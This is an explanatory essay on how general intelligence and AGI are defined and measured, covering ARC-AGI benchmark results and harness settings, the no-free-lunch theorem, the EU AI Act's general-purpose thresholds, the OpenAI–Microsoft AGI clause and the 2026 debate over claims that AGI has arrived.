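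Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that practice. If two systems with the same starting knowledge both learn to win 90% of their games, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, they are equally skilled but the first is more intelligent. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises doubts about whether the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to this one quantity. Chollet offers the definition as one useful definition among several.

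Under this definition, a language model's training text counts as practice. Its ability to translate is weak evidence of intelligence, because it was trained on an enormous number of translations. Chollet would also leave reading and writing out of a test of generality, although GPT-5 earned full marks for them in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. A fair test needs tasks that the model hasn't been prepared for, either through text from the web or by its developers.

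### A small ARC puzzle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles by hand and kept 600 of them hidden, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Here is a small puzzle in the same style. Letters stand for coloured squares and dots for empty ones.

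```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

. R .      . . .      G . .      . . .      R . .      ? ? ?
. . .  ->  . . .      . . Y  ->  . . .      B . G  ->  ? ? ?
B . .      B R .      . . .      G . Y      . . .      ? ? ?
```

In both examples, every coloured square moves straight down to the bottom row. In the test, two squares share the left column, and only one of them can have the bottom place. Most people would picture objects that fall and pile up, so the red square (R) comes to rest on the blue one (B):

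```
. . .
R . .
B . G
```

Neither example contains a pile, so the solver has to assume that two objects can't be in the same place. Chollet allows the puzzles to rely on assumptions like this one, which psychologists think people are born with. These assumptions concern objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows, so reading the web should help with them as little as possible.

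### From 3% to 95.8%, and from under 1% to 100%

The original puzzles were hard for AI for several years, until reasoning models nearly mastered them. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles in the same format. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize reported that people could solve every game. The blogger ddxgz describes 135 of the games in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* and gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The best score was still only 30.2% in late July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

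These are the main results, in per cent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | – | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
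| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |

For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the ARC-AGI-2 score is the one ARC Prize lists for the whole model family. The November scores on the standard harness appear in two posts by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness that produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapted one.

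Skill at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 did not automatically carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered the puzzles when it scored 7.8% on the games, although part of that gap came from the software around the model.

### What the harness remembers

In July 2026 two OpenAI employees investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

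They changed both settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize responded, according to the news site The Decoder, that official scores use one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

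By September ARC Prize was publishing results from both a standard harness and an adapted one. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. For this model, keeping earlier work raised scores more than reasoning longer about each move did.

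The like-for-like improvement is therefore from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 62.7%, not to 99.9%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

### Why a full score would not prove AGI

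ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure human efficiency, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games.

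GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two steps of a plan. This is good evidence that the model worked out rules during play and used them, which is much of what Chollet wanted to test.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, and that it warned at the launch that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. Someone learning a new job may have to decide what the goal is, deal with people who change their minds, and wait months to find out whether a decision was right. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a small sample of those skills.

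Counting actions also measures only the practice a model gets inside the game. Chollet's definition includes all the system's earlier practice, which outsiders rarely know about. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, argued that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training covered. Human players also bring years of experience, though far less text. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model's efficiency on the 135 new ones would be less impressive, but the score alone could not reveal that training.

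*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compared several kinds of definition of AGI using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It found that the evidence did not support the claim that AGI had arrived under Chollet's definition. The best competition entry of 2025 had solved only 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. That result is now out of date, but the doubts about scope and earlier practice remain.

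### No free lunch

The two examples in the falling-squares puzzle don't logically determine the test answer, because for any answer, some rule fits both examples and produces it. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, extends this point to all learning.

Suppose a hidden rule gives "yes" or "no" for each of four inputs. There are 16 such rules. Once you have seen the answers for three inputs, two rules still fit, one giving "yes" for the fourth input and the other "no". If all 16 were equally likely at the start, no method can predict the fourth answer better than a coin toss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example with 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs. After three observations, about 288 quintillion rules still fit, divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for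 any unseen input.

All learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, so a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. A learner can't avoid this by using experience to learn which kinds of problem to expect, because that is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every successful learner starts with some bias that did not come from its data.

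*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that the no free lunch theorem, often taken to rule out any general-purpose learner, does so only if all rules are equally likely. Under that assumption, almost all data would look like random noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real data are full of patterns and that GPT models prefer simple sequences even before any training. A learner that expects simple patterns can therefore do well on a very wide range of real problems, though it will do badly on noise that nobody needs to predict.

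Legg and Hutter's weights build in the same preference for simplicity, so the theorem doesn't make their score meaningless. But someone still has to choose what counts as simple, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Ebtekar and colleagues note that choosing a suitable language can make any preference look like one for simplicity. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is small for reasonable languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to simplicity altogether.

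### LeCun and Hassabis: are people general?

In December 2025 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that people seem general only to themselves. He said they are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

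Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he said a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

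Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because with the time and memory people actually have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest. It proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. It would judge these systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks.

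Chollet had already made many of the same arguments as LeCun in 2019. People are very good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods. They navigate well in two dimensions but hardly at all in four. Chollet concluded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and that AI researchers should measure machines against it anyway, because human tasks are the only ones we know how to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues call this idea of limited generality a contradiction in terms. But "general" can describe breadth within a limited domain, as in a general hospital, which treats many kinds of illness but only in people.

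Hassabis's argument from computability doesn't settle much either. ENIAC could run very different programs too, but people had to write them. Chollet's definition depends on how quickly a system finds the right program for a new task by itself. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads its resources over many tasks will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. That is often true, as Gato's Atari scores showed, but training on one task can also help with another. For example, training on mathematics improved small models' programming.

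The two sides agree that people can learn an impressive range of things and that this range is a tiny part of what is computable. They disagree about whether to call that range "general". A model trained on human writing is specialised in much the same way as people are, which is useful if it is meant to do human work. Hassabis also said at Davos in January 2026 that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

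LeCun has also said that intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing this, and the best models now pass. A sceptic can still object that a model trained on most of the web always has prior training.

### Learning that lasts

A person who plays fifty of these games will probably be better at the fifty-first and will still remember some of them next month. What a language model learns in context is lost when the context ends, unless software saves it.

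The ARC tests don't require lasting learning. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, points out that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within one puzzle, not learning over a long period. The notes in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness likewise last for only one game. If testers score each task separately, a system that forgets everything between tasks can get full marks, even though Chollet's definition requires efficient learning.

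Legg and Hutter's formula is stricter on this point. For example, an environment could show the agent a password, wait for a billion moves, and then reward the agent for repeating it. A very short program can describe this environment, so the formula gives it a fairly large weight, but an agent that can take in only a limited amount of text at once would fail in it.

A harness can store skills as well as notes. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. In one maze game it wrote a program to find its way, then another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. If a harness kept such programs for later games, the model could build a library of skills. Testers could measure whether it was learning by giving it a long series of related games, with and without the library, and checking whether it needed fewer actions in the later ones.

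## A law and a contract that had to define generality

Researchers can leave open how many skills a system needs to count as general, but a law or contract that depends on the term has to define it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties, including filing documents, for companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would lose certain rights under its licence once OpenAI achieved AGI. Both definitions were hard to apply as written, so EU officials added a threshold based on arithmetic operations, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used one based on profit.

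### What the AI Act means by "general-purpose"

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies whether a company offers the model as an online service or a download, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

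The article also mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, where the right answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. This is only an example, so a model trained entirely by reinforcement learning would also qualify if it could do enough.

According to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the definition of a general-purpose model should be based on what the model can do, and a model is distinct from an AI system. A model can therefore be general-purpose even when it is used in an airline's narrow chatbot.

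Under Recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would arguably have qualified, even though it performed most tasks poorly.

### Counting operations instead of tasks

The definition doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform, or how well. In July 2025 the EU's executive body tried to make it easier to apply with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, and that companies needed conditions they could check easily. Its test has two parts:

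- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text description.

For most language models, a company can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One model in the guidelines has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, just above the threshold. Another model is larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but it falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations.

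By the same formula, GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations and would meet the threshold. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, and would have needed more than 1,000 passes through them to reach it. The threshold therefore falls between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is also roughly where learning from the prompt became useful.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research.

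The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Agüera y Arcas made a similar argument when he called language "AGI-complete", but the Commission claims only that models that generate language can usually do more things than models that don't, which is easier to defend.

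### A chess model, a transcriber and a language model

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, so it allows exceptions in both directions. A model that passes the numerical test isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the test is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range. These are some of the guidelines' examples:

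| Model | Operations | Passes the numerical test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it produces text | No |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it produces speech | No |
| Chess or video-game player | 10²⁴ | No, because of its output | No |
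| Weather model | 10²⁴ | No, because of its output | No |

The numerical test does not distinguish the transcription model from the language model, since both took 10²⁴ operations to train and both produce text. They differ only in the range of tasks they can perform. The chess model fails because of the kind of output it produces, regardless of how well it plays.

A chess model like Karvonen's is a harder case, because it writes its moves as text. The guidelines count computer code as text but don't mention game records. Karvonen's model was far too small for this to matter, but a company could train a similar one with 10²⁴ operations. Even if its moves counted as language, the model would still fall outside the definition, because it could only play chess.

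The numerical test would wrongly include six of the guidelines' nine examples of excluded models, and the Commission excludes each of the six based on the range of tasks it can do. Two of the six are image-editing tools, which the guidelines count as passing the numerical test because they generate images. The number is therefore not needed to decide the easy cases. The guidelines are less helpful for a model that can transcribe, translate and summarise but do little else, or for one like Gato, whose engineers chose its 604 tasks.

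The Commission may use benchmarks in future to decide such cases. Its guidelines are not binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### High capability is a separate category

The Act expects a general-purpose model to perform tasks "competently", but not necessarily as well as a person. The basic duties that come with the general-purpose label are modest. The company has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

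Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A model enters this category if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The comparison is with other models, not with people, so the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve.

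The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵. A company can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results, but it can't keep the model out of the category by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative.

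Counting operations has a clear advantage over testing abilities because a company can do it in advance. If a company can foresee that a model will cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if there is no finished model to test yet.

Under the Act, a system must be general-purpose to enter the category, and its level of capability is considered only after that. AlphaFold is superhuman by DeepMind's scheme, but it only predicts protein shapes, so better predictions would not qualify it.

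EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged, but changes the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of smaller companies.

Enforcement was the main change in 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

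### OpenAI's charter: better than people at most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Unlike the AI Act, it requires the system to outperform humans and to work largely on its own. A model that drafts better contracts than most lawyers but needs a lawyer to direct every step would not be highly autonomous.

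"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose there are ten occupations with equal numbers of workers, and a system outperforms people in six of them, but those six account for only 30% of all wages. The system would meet the definition measured by jobs but not by wages. The charter also doesn't specify whether a system has to beat the average worker or the best one. Unlike DeepMind's levels, it doesn't exclude physical work, so a system confined to a computer might fall short however well it reasoned.

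OpenAI attached a commitment to this definition. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger would require someone to forecast AGI as well as recognise it.

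OpenAI has not always described AGI the same way. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and economic value. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than the charter did.

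### The clause in the Microsoft contract

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the two companies' statements about their agreement. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle when that had happened, and OpenAI would benefit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

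In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, that maximum was about $100 billion.

This makes some sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full, but it is a very odd definition of general intelligence. A narrow product could meet it, such as a program that only traded shares, if it traded them well enough. A system that could do almost any job might fail if competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The figure would also have left room for dispute, since the reported test was whether systems were *able* to generate the profits, which someone would have had to estimate.

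In October 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. A panel removes some of the conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a standard to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged".

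They removed the link two months later. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. Dates and a payment cap now set the limits that the definition of AGI used to set. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, Microsoft's licence no longer depended on whether that was true.

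### Three standards, three different answers

| Text | Breadth | Level | Autonomy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | A wide range of distinct tasks | Competent, with no human standard | Not required | The company first, then the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | High | Nobody named |
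| Microsoft contract, as reported | None required | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not required | From October 2025, OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify |

GPT-3 would probably have been a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but it was far from AGI under the charter. The share-trading program could have been AGI under the reported contract without meeting either of the other definitions. Today's leading language models clearly meet the Act's definition. Establishing whether they meet the charter's is much harder, because it would require comparing them with people across most of the economy, including in manual work.

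The law and the contract also handle disputes differently. Under the law, a company that thinks the Commission has wrongly placed its model in the systemic-risk category can submit evidence, see the file and receive a decision with reasons. Under the contract, an expert panel had the power for six months to reject any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Since the contract changed, OpenAI can apply its charter's definition without any outside body's agreement.

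## The claims of 2026 that general intelligence has arrived

Microsoft's licence no longer depends on whether AGI has arrived, so the question is now a matter for public argument. In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that general intelligence had arrived. Two technology executives made similar claims in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but gave few reasons. Some critics dispute what the models can do, while others accept the models' abilities but disagree about what "general" requires.

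### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It then describes general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains, so depth corresponds to level.

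They set no exact threshold for general intelligence because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they rely on the clear cases of people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set aside LeCun's view that even people don't have general intelligence.

They argue largely by rejecting requirements they consider too strict. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that a system can have general intelligence even if it makes mistakes, since few people know even their own field perfectly. It can also lack some skills, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It doesn't have to work like a human brain or be superintelligent, meaning smarter than people.

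This standard compares a system with one person, so it is easier to meet than DeepMind's Competent AGI level, which a system could miss even if its abilities were broader than any individual's.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Do leading models meet it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
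| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people make them |

Alfredo Vannacci's critical response, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, summarises the evidence Chen and colleagues use: models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and transfer skills between distant subjects. From this evidence Chen and colleagues make an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. They want us to judge machines as we judge other people. We judge whether people understand something from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and become more confident as examples accumulate.

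Chen and colleagues also use this evidence to answer the "parrot" objection. If models could only recombine patterns from their training text, they would fail at truly new problems, and they don't. Critics also say that models lack an internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as what a tent would do if someone removed a pole.

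Another objection is that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They also deny that a system has to set its own goals to be intelligent, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

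### Is the same behaviour equally good evidence from a machine?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. A large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, as Block had argued. Maudlin thinks it also matters where the answers come from. A quick look is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Likewise, a good answer from a person with no phone is better evidence of intelligence than one from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers.

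The look-up table shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues claim only that intelligence is the best explanation for a language model's answers, and the model is far too small to contain a look-up table that could explain them instead. Maudlin replies that language models merely show that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being impossibly large. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Maudlin also said that no performance could be good enough by itself, so on this view no test result alone could establish AGI.

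In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how the human mind works, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. But engineers built language models, and Vannacci holds that statistical optimisation of token prediction already explains their behaviour. On this argument, establishing AGI would require showing that the mechanism can't fully account for what a model does.

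We know more about how models came to be than about how minds did, as the letter says, but knowing how a network was trained is different from knowing what it learned. Karvonen's chess network learned by predicting characters, but researchers had to examine it to find out that it tracked the board. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* piece, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Post-training also rewards models for results, so token prediction is only part of the mechanism.

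Another problem with Vannacci's test is that no physical system could pass it. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. A mechanism can explain a system's intelligence rather than disprove it. Vannacci could reply that token prediction is the wrong kind of mechanism, but that would need a separate argument about which mechanisms are compatible with intelligence.

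Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a different objection: developers design models to produce language that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat that language as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust a chat in which a model seems wise or sympathetic. It matters less for a computer program or a mathematical proof, which either works or doesn't. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

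A related dispute is whether models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between their training examples. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), two commenters with technical backgrounds said they do. Another contributor, citing a paper by LeCun and others, replied that the claim is hard even to define. Suppose a new text has 100 independent features, each with a 95% chance of falling within the range found in the training examples. The chance that all 100 do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Almost every new text would then fall outside that range on at least one feature, so anything a model did with it would count as extrapolation. The contributor thinks it is more useful to study which procedures a model has learned.

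There is also experimental evidence that models and people can reach the same answers in different ways. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 2025 study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

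This could be a serious weakness in practical work, but it showed up in the models' behaviour, so it is more a reason to use better tests than to distrust behavioural evidence. It also complicates Chen and colleagues' defence of models that make things up, which is that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends, and that people could check whether the professor's errors occur there. Two systems can make the same number of mistakes but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

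### Which abilities does "almost all" include?

Daniel Story, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, noticed that the definition in *Nature* changes during the article. Chen and colleagues start with almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which might include controlling one's movements. When critics say that this requires a body, they accuse the critics of anthropocentric bias. But their own definition uses humans as the standard. An alien communicating by radio may be intelligent yet unable to do some of the tasks the definition requires.

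Will Conner adds that the examples show only that a system without a body could be *intelligent*, which is not the same as *generally* intelligent. Hawking also had a body and pursued his own goals, so he is a poor example of intelligence without either. Conner thinks people who insist on a body are often really concerned with whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings. A language model that runs code and reads the error messages gets some feedback of this kind, though much less than a child learning to walk.

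*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects to the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues would avoid some of this confusion by limiting their claim to tasks that people can do through text, images and software, just as DeepMind's scheme leaves out physical skills. People in this part of the debate disagree about whether general intelligence must include physical tasks, but none of them disputes that a language model has no body.

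Some mental work is missing from the training text too. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because models learn from written judgments, but judges, especially in appeal courts, often decide partly for reasons they don't write down. If he is right, models have a gap in practical reasoning, one of the domains Chen and colleagues include in breadth. Researchers could test his claim by comparing models' decisions with those of judges in new cases.

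Quattrociocchi and colleagues think Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High benchmark scores don't establish such competence, because companies train models on similar questions, and a model may do much worse when real conditions differ slightly from the test. They also point out that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long projects and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

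Gubrud's original definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work, so economic definitions are not simply a later distortion, and the history Quattrociocchi and colleagues give is too simple. They also use economic evidence themselves, such as an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues reject economic standards because a person can be intelligent without being profitable. Slow adoption can also have causes other than limits in AI's abilities, such as firms not having reorganised their work.

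Whether the models are reliable is a factual question, and the answer changes as they improve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the models' solutions to some of Erdős's problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, and added that problems can stay unsolved because they are obscure. The unit distance problem was famous, so obscurity doesn't explain why it stayed unsolved. The description of quick recombination partly fits its solution, but human mathematicians also rely heavily on known techniques.

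### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

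Brockman was a little more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next one would probably "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on the moment AGI arrived, but that hadn't happened.

Brockman most emphasised Astra's ability to use a computer. Earlier models could work with a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and many programs had no way to attach one. Brockman called Astra almost a "universal connector", because it can read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard as a person does. This claim about breadth concerns how many programs the model can operate, not how well it does the work.

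The interviewer asked whether AGI would have to keep learning, as a person does. Brockman thought it was a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such notes as a workaround that hides a missing ability. So they could disagree with Brockman about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed about everything it can remember.

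Earlier in the year, Brockman had also said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that they could go all the way to AGI. Astra can't show that imitating text was enough to reach AGI, because OpenAI has also trained its recent models in other ways.

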